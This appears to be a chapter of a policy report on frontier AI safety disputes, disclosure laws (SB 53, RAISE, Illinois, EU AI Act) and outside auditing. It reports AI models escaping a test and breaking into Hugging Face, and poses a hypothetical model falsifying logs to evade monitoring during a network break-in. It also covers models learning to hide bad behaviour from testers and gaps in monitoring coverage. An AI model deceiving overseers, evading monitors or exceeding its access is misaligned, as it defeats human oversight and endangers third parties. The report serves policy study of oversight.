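Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

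*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Jacob Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the AI race because nobody else would act responsibly. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports.

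Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. This counts against the suspicion that he was promoting the company, though it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and writing that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that current models posed a low risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His percentage is a personal guess, but his statement about the missing plan is better evidence because he is in a position to know and saying so was unlikely to help a company about to offer shares.

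Anthropic told CNBC that it had always been open about AI's benefits and risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when to slow development. Citing the policy was a weak reply to someone worried about an AI race, because seven months earlier the company had removed the firm version of its commitment to slow down.

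David Robinson's departure from OpenAI, less than a month later, is more closely connected to public disclosure. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the company's safety framework. In an Atlantic essay published on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

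Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they get worse as models become more capable. He wanted developers to work more like the operators of nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that he wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and wanted it in place before anyone builds much more capable systems.

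OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without releasing it to the public, which supports the first claim. The cancellation does not fully answer Robinson, because OpenAI discovered the problem only after it had built the model and planned the launch.

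People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, and those who stay may have large sums at stake. Neither man's departure can show how careful his employer usually is. The two cases are informative because both men blamed the pace of competition or product launches, and neither thought better public relations would help.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short text called the MisAnthropic Statement. It accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, weakening its own safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).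 At least 80 well-known people had signed by then, and the center later counted more than 1,000.

The signatories disagree about much else. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI development to slow down, while Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur, wants it to speed up. Some also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Tegmark's institute ranked Anthropic first in its safety index and gave xAI a failing grade.

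Tegmark can accept that ranking and sign the statement without contradicting himself, because the safest of nine companies may still be unsafe. But the statement's wording makes it easy to confuse relative safety with absolute safety. Someone who switched from Claude to a competitor's model after reading it would be choosing a company that the institute rates lower. Nathan Lambert, one of the harshest critics of Fable 5's silent safeguard, found the statement too strong. It also contains no new evidence about Anthropic's models and no specific request to investors.

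Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The sale went ahead the next day.

The center raised another problem that may matter more for public trust. It says Anthropic's leaders built most of the field of AI safety and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said some organisations had agreed with the statement in private but refused to sign for such reasons. The center is a party to the dispute, and nobody can check his account of private conversations. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and much of that money could go to AI safety. O'Neill's remedy for distrust depends on independent specialists, and donations on this scale could leave few with no connection to the company they are assessing.

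### Which conflicts would remain without competitors?

Imagining a single frontier developer with no competitors helps separate inherent conflicts from those caused by rivalry. The developer would still have to decide how to handle requests that could help either an attacker or a defender, so some harmless users would lose out. Its more autonomous models would still be harder to supervise. It would also know far more about its models than anyone else and have reasons to describe them favourably, so outsiders would still wonder about its motives.

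Other conflicts would mostly disappear. The developer could spend months making a classifier more precise before launch, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 with broad filters to get it out sooner. Nobody could suspect the developer of restricting AI research to hinder competitors, because it would have none. It could also pause without losing its lead.

The pause is worth working through, because the conflict depends on what developers want. Suppose that there are two developers, and that each rates the possible outcomes for itself as follows:

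| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 4 | 1 |
| It continues | 3 | 2 |

Both developers prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. But a developer that pauses while the other continues gets the worst result, so it should pause only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause too. At even odds, pausing and continuing have the same average payoff of 2.5. Two developers who fear a catastrophe can therefore keep racing only because neither believes the other will stop.

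Now suppose a developer values being ahead more, and rates continuing alone at 5 instead of 3. It then does better by continuing, whether or not the other developer stops. No amount of reassurance will persuade it to stop, so somebody would have to force it to.

Anthropic says it is in the first situation. In June it proposed a temporary worldwide halt to frontier development, provided that no competitor used the halt to get ahead. The signatories of the November statement suspect something closer to the second. As long as each company expects the others to continue, the public can't tell from its behaviour whether it is racing reluctantly or eagerly.

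Developers could start to build confidence in one another on a smaller scale. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly reached an agreement to stress-test each other's public models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*.

Competition between developers also benefits the public. Customers who dislike one company's safeguards can go to another, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led to the discovery of similar failures elsewhere. A single developer would face no pressure from departing customers or rivals' disclosures. It would also hold the concentrated power that many of Anthropic's critics fear, and the public would have no other developer to compare it with.

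## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Developers competing with one another have little reason to publish bad news about themselves. Since 2025, lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have tried to give them a legal reason to do so.

California's law, SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word.

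The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that covers these models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

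| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027, framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Public gets | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content, and summaries of the framework and risk report where "necessary" |
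| Only officials get | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Incident reports, and the full risk report on each model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
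| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No section on them | Protects safety staff | General EU directive |

### What the public gets

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. Each developer decides what to promise in its framework, but it must keep those promises. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

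A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card counts if it contains this information. If the law had been in force in March 2025, Google could not lawfully have released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, assuming the model was above the computing threshold.

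SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

European officials get much more detail than American readers do. A company that follows the code gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an unredacted report on each model. The report includes all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an outline of the company's plans for the next six months. The company normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. But it has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary"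 to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it could argue that publication is rarely necessary. The Act guarantees the public one document, a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists this summary among the duties of every provider of general-purpose models.

### One incident under four sets of rules

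Suppose that on Monday 6 March 2028, when all four sets of rules apply in full, a large developer discovers that one of its models has been falsifying its activity logs. The company sells the model in America and Europe and also uses it to write code. The false logs hid the model's actions while it broke into an electricity company's network. The break-in hurt nobody and did not interrupt the power supply.

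The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". One way to meet it is for a model to deceive its developer in order to get around monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers might dispute the last part. If they accept it, the deadlines fall like this:

| Date | Who hears | What they learn |
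|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2028 | An office in New York's financial regulator, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description |
| 11 March | EU AI Office | The victim, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response |
| 21 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same as New York and Illinois |
| 8 April | EU AI Office | An update, if the incident is still unresolved |
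| About 1 January 2029 | State legislators and governors, in annual reports | Anonymised, combined information about all incidents |

The date for Europe applies if the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the code sets a five-day deadline. Serious disruption of the power supply would have shortened the deadline to two days. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would have required the company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

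The public might therefore have to wait almost ten months, and would then read about an unnamed company. People could hear sooner if the electricity company or the developer chose to speak. The developer might also give a clue by revising its framework, because it would have to justify the change, though it could do so without mentioning the break-in. It could lawfully say nothing, but if it claimed in April that its monitoring had never failed, it would risk a fine for misleading the public.

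If the model had falsified no logs and had simply escaped from a badly isolated test, the company would probably not have to tell any of the three states. Without deception, an incident must be reported only if it involves a death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The year's best-known AI safety failure therefore did not have to be reported under the first American law written for such failures. The European code is broader because it covers cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt, but any report to the AI Office would have been confidential.

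The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the company "discovers" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* warns company lawyers that the law does not define that word. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay reporting. If the Hugging Face incident had qualified, a New York regulator could have asked whether OpenAI's staff already knew enough on 27 June, when they let the test continue after an alert.

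### Why so much is confidential

In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that public trust would benefit from more information about frontier AI. But they exempted incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law, because publishing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois similarly exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk.

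Security is a good reason for withholding details in the first few weeks. An account of how a model got past its monitors would help attackers until the company had fixed the flaw, and it might name a victim who was still exposed. The exemptions have no expiry date, even though this reason weakens with time.

Another argument for confidentiality is that companies will report more frankly if the public doesn't see their reports. The state laws only partly support this argument, because a report can still expose a company to legal action. Illinois sends reports straight to the attorney general, who can sue for a fine, and New York's office must consider passing them on. None of the three laws bars officials from using a report against the company that filed it. Under the European code, reporting an incident is at least not an admission of wrongdoing.

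The annual summaries are meant to make up for some of the secrecy, but few companies train models this large. If a state receives two reports in a year, any useful description will reveal who filed them, and readers will learn very little from a description vague enough to protect the companies.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to private channels, which cannot by themselves create trust. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), it reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and about possible effects on jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organisations had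 made moderate progress since 2025 on reporting incidents and misuse, while the rest had made only limited progress.

The word "increasingly" needs qualification. The state laws made frameworks and transparency reports compulsory without taking documents away from the public. Companies must now also give officials in California quarterly summaries of internal risk, which they did not have to give anyone before. The public gets more than it did, but officials have gained more. The Partnership is still right about trust. A confidential report can justify public confidence only if people rely on the official who reads it, and in Pew's survey more Americans distrusted their government to regulate AI effectively than trusted it. An official who cannot name the company or describe what it did can give them little reason for confidence.

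### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people who could reveal that a confidential report is wrong or missing. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also forbids contracts that prevent such disclosures. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on their response. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

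The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower section is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably have covered David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, but probably not Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic. Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's section does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper or posts on X, and both men went public in one of these ways.

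Illinois copied most of these rules. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so staff there rely on general employment law. In Europe, the code defers to an existing EU directive, but the experts who led drafting of its safety chapter wrote in 2025 that current legal protections were limited.

### Would anyone have to tell a user about a silent safeguard?

The disclosure laws almost certainly do not require a company to tell users when it has weakened their answers. The nearest rule, in SB 53, requires a company to publish "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the use of a model. Anthropic's original safeguard in Fable 5 arguably fell under this rule, and the company described it in the system card, where the law allows such information to be published. SB 53 does not require a company to tell the affected user as well, and the New York and Illinois texts add nothing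 on this point.

Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Claude users already know that Claude is an AI, and the rules don't require a company to tell them whether it has made the AI worse for a particular request. The AI Office would probably find out, because a company's report on a model must describe all its safety measures and their limits. The company must also give some documentation to businesses that build products on the model. The EU requires platforms to tell people when they demote a post, but it has no equivalent rule for AI answers.

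Laws against deceiving customers are a better route. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, says that an attorney general using such state laws must prove that the company engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, but not that any particular consumer suffered harm. A company can also deceive by leaving out something that matters to the buyer.

Under that test, the rerouting in Codex looks the most open to legal challenge of the three hidden measures, because some customers selected one model and received work from another. OpenAI could answer that it had published the policy. Anthropic never sold one model as another, but it left the silent safeguard out of its launch post, and a court would have to decide whether the passage in the system card made up for that omission. The court might also ask whether AI developers who buy computing services need the protection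 that ordinary shoppers get.

Even a successful case would not create a duty to notify users individually. A company could avoid deception by telling users prominently, before they pay, that it weakens some answers without telling them when it does so.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. The group also argued that OpenAI should have resolved any uncertainty about the rules before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing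 the state's laws.

After the Hugging Face break-in, officials mostly used older laws. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 15 states that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and said developers had a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

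California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped. Bonta said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

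Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53. Other developers can still take the allegation about assurances as a warning that a company may be sued over its public statements about safety. That should discourage empty promises, but it may also discourage candour, because the public learned of the missed warnings from OpenAI's own report in August.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. It can also demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where these are not enough. These discussions began a year earlier, but outsiders can't see what they achieve. Staffing may also limit enforcement. An official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, 38 of them on its safety team.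 The experts behind the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for that team.

### Do these laws only produce paperwork?

Johnston's complaint about SB 53 is also the main objection to it. If companies write their own frameworks, a careless company can comply fully by promising little, while a careful one that promises more exposes itself to fines. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach". The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty equals about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its average rate for the first nine months of 2026. At the European rate of 3 percent, a fine on those nine months' revenue would be almost $1 billion.

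Since 2026, California law has required companies to follow their frameworks, which were previously only promises. A prosecutor can now demand the documents that show a violation, but this is useful only if someone investigates.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks on compliance. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy.

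These audits test compliance, not whether the models are safe. How well outsiders can check safety depends on their methods and access. SB 1047, the California bill that was vetoed, also included audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, expects audits to return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

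Companies also object to following different rules in each state. Law firms disagree about how much the rules differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a single template that three states now share. The second description fits the statutes better. One framework and one system card could satisfy all three states with small additions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The rules do differ on registration, audits and whistleblowers, but these are extra duties that do not contradict one another. The objection would be much stronger if a fourth state adopted its own definitions.

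The objection that these laws burden small firms is the weakest, at least in America. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework or an audit. It must publish a basic report with each frontier model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but all three states fine only large developers for breaking these rules. The laws may require too little of smaller firms, since a small company can train a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this and said that more legislation might be necessary.

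Europe's threshold is more likely to apply to companies it wasn't intended for. The experts who led the work on the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold. The code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies.

### Federal law

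As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed an equivalent of these state laws. In September, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. Dario Amodei has since proposed federal legislation that would go well beyond disclosure.

President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that at the end of September, he and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". A voluntary statement gives a prosecutor much less to enforce than SB 53 does. In December 2025, Trump had signed an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI. Wiener called it absurd for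 Washington to pass no rules and tell the states not to pass any either.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its law only if the substitute also requires independent audits. A weak federal law that expressly overrode state laws would bypass all of these conditions and could leave the public with less information than California requires now.

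## Can outsiders check what developers say?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, but only to check whether the developers have followed the rules on frameworks and disclosure. Outsiders with enough access could check much more, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how they might do it. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI models, so some of the people who would carry out such audits helped to design them.

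### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a company commits in its framework to adding stronger safeguards before it releases any model that scores above 50 on a test of hacking skill. An outside tester can run the test and report that a new model scores 45. That result is useful information about the model, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. To establish that, an auditor would have to confirm that the company ran the test before launch, on the version it released, and that no manager overruled the result. Even then, the company could release a dangerous model if 50 is too high a limit or the test misses skills that attackers need, so somebody also has to judge whether the framework is good enough.

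Most outside work so far has consisted of testing. Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of frameworks, but only from the published text. Quality is hard to audit because the auditor needs a standard to compare the framework with. Brundage and colleagues find few such standards in existing law. They mention a proposal in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies would work out how to stay below it.

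Testing may also become less informative as models improve. In its June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to escape detection. A few weeks of testing before release can't settle whether a model behaves better or has learned to hide bad behaviour, so evaluators would need to see inside the company's own systems.

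### How an audit would work

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The auditor would look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. The company may use internal versions with fewer safeguards than the one the auditor saw. It may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it may secure its model weights badly, in which case a thief could run the model without the safeguards on the public product. So the auditor also needs to know what computing hardware the company has, what it uses the hardware for, and who decides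 when a model is ready.

Auditors' access determines what they can find out. With black-box access, they send requests to the model and read its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning. White-box access covers the weights and all internal calculations. Auditors may also need material from outside the model, including training data, records of past incidents, notes of decisions and interviews with staff. They need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what could happen if those safeguards failed.

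Before the auditor finished the report, the company could correct factual errors and respond to the findings. The full report would then go to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. The report would list the conditions its conclusions depended on, such as the model version and filter settings, and the conclusions would lapse if any of these changed significantly.

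Companies have good reasons to worry about outside audits. An auditor could leak a training method to a competitor, or a thief could steal it from the auditor. Other industries limit such risks. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read a company's confidential files in a sealed-off environment while staying out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could likewise work on company premises and devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks, and each could see only part of the material. Privacy software may also help. OpenMined has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's test, but so far only on small models that aren't used in products.

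A company that sees an auditor's test questions can train its model to answer them, so companies would have to promise not to read, keep or train on the auditor's material. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, so that companies could not use confidentiality to hide anything embarrassing.

### Four levels of assurance

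Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how far an audit's conclusion can be relied on, since a three-week test should not produce the same certificate as a three-year inspection. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor relies on | What a good result would justify believing | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, a few internal documents and the company's word | Standard tests found no obvious danger in this system | The company may not do what its documents describe, and its other systems may be worse |
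| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Repeats of the company's tests, internal records, interviews across departments | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, hidden training runs, skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | The company has no large undisclosed training runs and is not cutting corners in any major way | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
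| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks for altered hardware | The company is complying, even if it would cheat given the chance | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all developers whose models are within a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

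The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in show how the levels differ. A level 1 audit of a public model would probably not have found that other models had reached the internet in May, because this happened during the company's internal use of AI. A level 2 auditor would have asked for records of past incidents and interviewed people in several departments, and would have had a fair chance of hearing about it if somebody had treated it as an incident. A level 3 auditor could have seen the warnings as they arrived, but would still have had to recognise their importance, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do.

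### Who grants access, who pays and who edits

METR started by testing individual models and has moved towards assessing whole companies. It announced plans in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to periodically assess each developer's risk of losing control of its AI. It then ran a pilot on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies took part voluntarily, so any of them could decline next time.

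After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text said otherwise. METR made a similar statement about the four-company pilot. Such statements are very useful because they let readers know whether anything important is missing.

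CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood had deep access to OpenAI's internal systems for a review published in October, and estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of traffic from the company's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards and now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

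The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They also had not verified the fixes.

By mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators better terms. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, reports that they committed to giving evaluators the same access as employees. They also said evaluators could publish without the companies' editorial control, apart from limited redactions. The October review doesn't show whether OpenAI will keep this promise,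 because the researchers did the work in July and August, but the next review should.

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. The institute therefore does not need fees from the companies it tests, but it does need their cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. OpenAI also benefits from them. In 2025, the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

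The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most other government testers, though what it publishes is still limited. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, so readers rarely know whether a company could have delayed or blocked a finding.

### When the company chooses its auditor

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessment of frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, AI companies have in many cases paid the outside assessors for testing services, and have also hired away their staff with better pay and shares. An evaluator who hopes for another contract, another invitation or a job has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current audit is fixed.

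The best-known example of an auditor's conflict of interest is Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, the American energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Andersen was earning $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it. Financial regulators now restrict the advisory work that auditors can do for companies they audit. They also worry when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees.

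Few AI auditors could meet that last test. If every client pays the same, a firm needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15 percent. If each of the twelve companies that METR counted with published safety frameworks hired one auditor, only one firm could meet the test without other clients, and a firm with no competitors could become too important to dismiss. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or auditors that also have clients outside frontier AI.

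Brundage and colleagues would prefer that audits not rely on payment by the audited company. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if an audit is too lenient. A regulator could pay from a central fund, or the industry could finance audits through a levy. Nguyen wants the companies to support an independent grant-making body. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well each works. The best available evidence comes from factories in India.

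### The Gujarat pollution experiment

In Gujarat, India, certain heavily polluting factories must hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state pollution regulator. The rules included safeguards, such as a ban on auditing the same factory more than three years in a row and the power to strike off dishonest auditors. But regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

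Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. The regulator approved the changes and had members on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Of 473 factories, the researchers randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules were:

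- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

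Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to factories still under the old rules and found that the usual reports were often false. For particles in smoke, auditors put only 7 percent of these factories over the legal limit, while the engineers put 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

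The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

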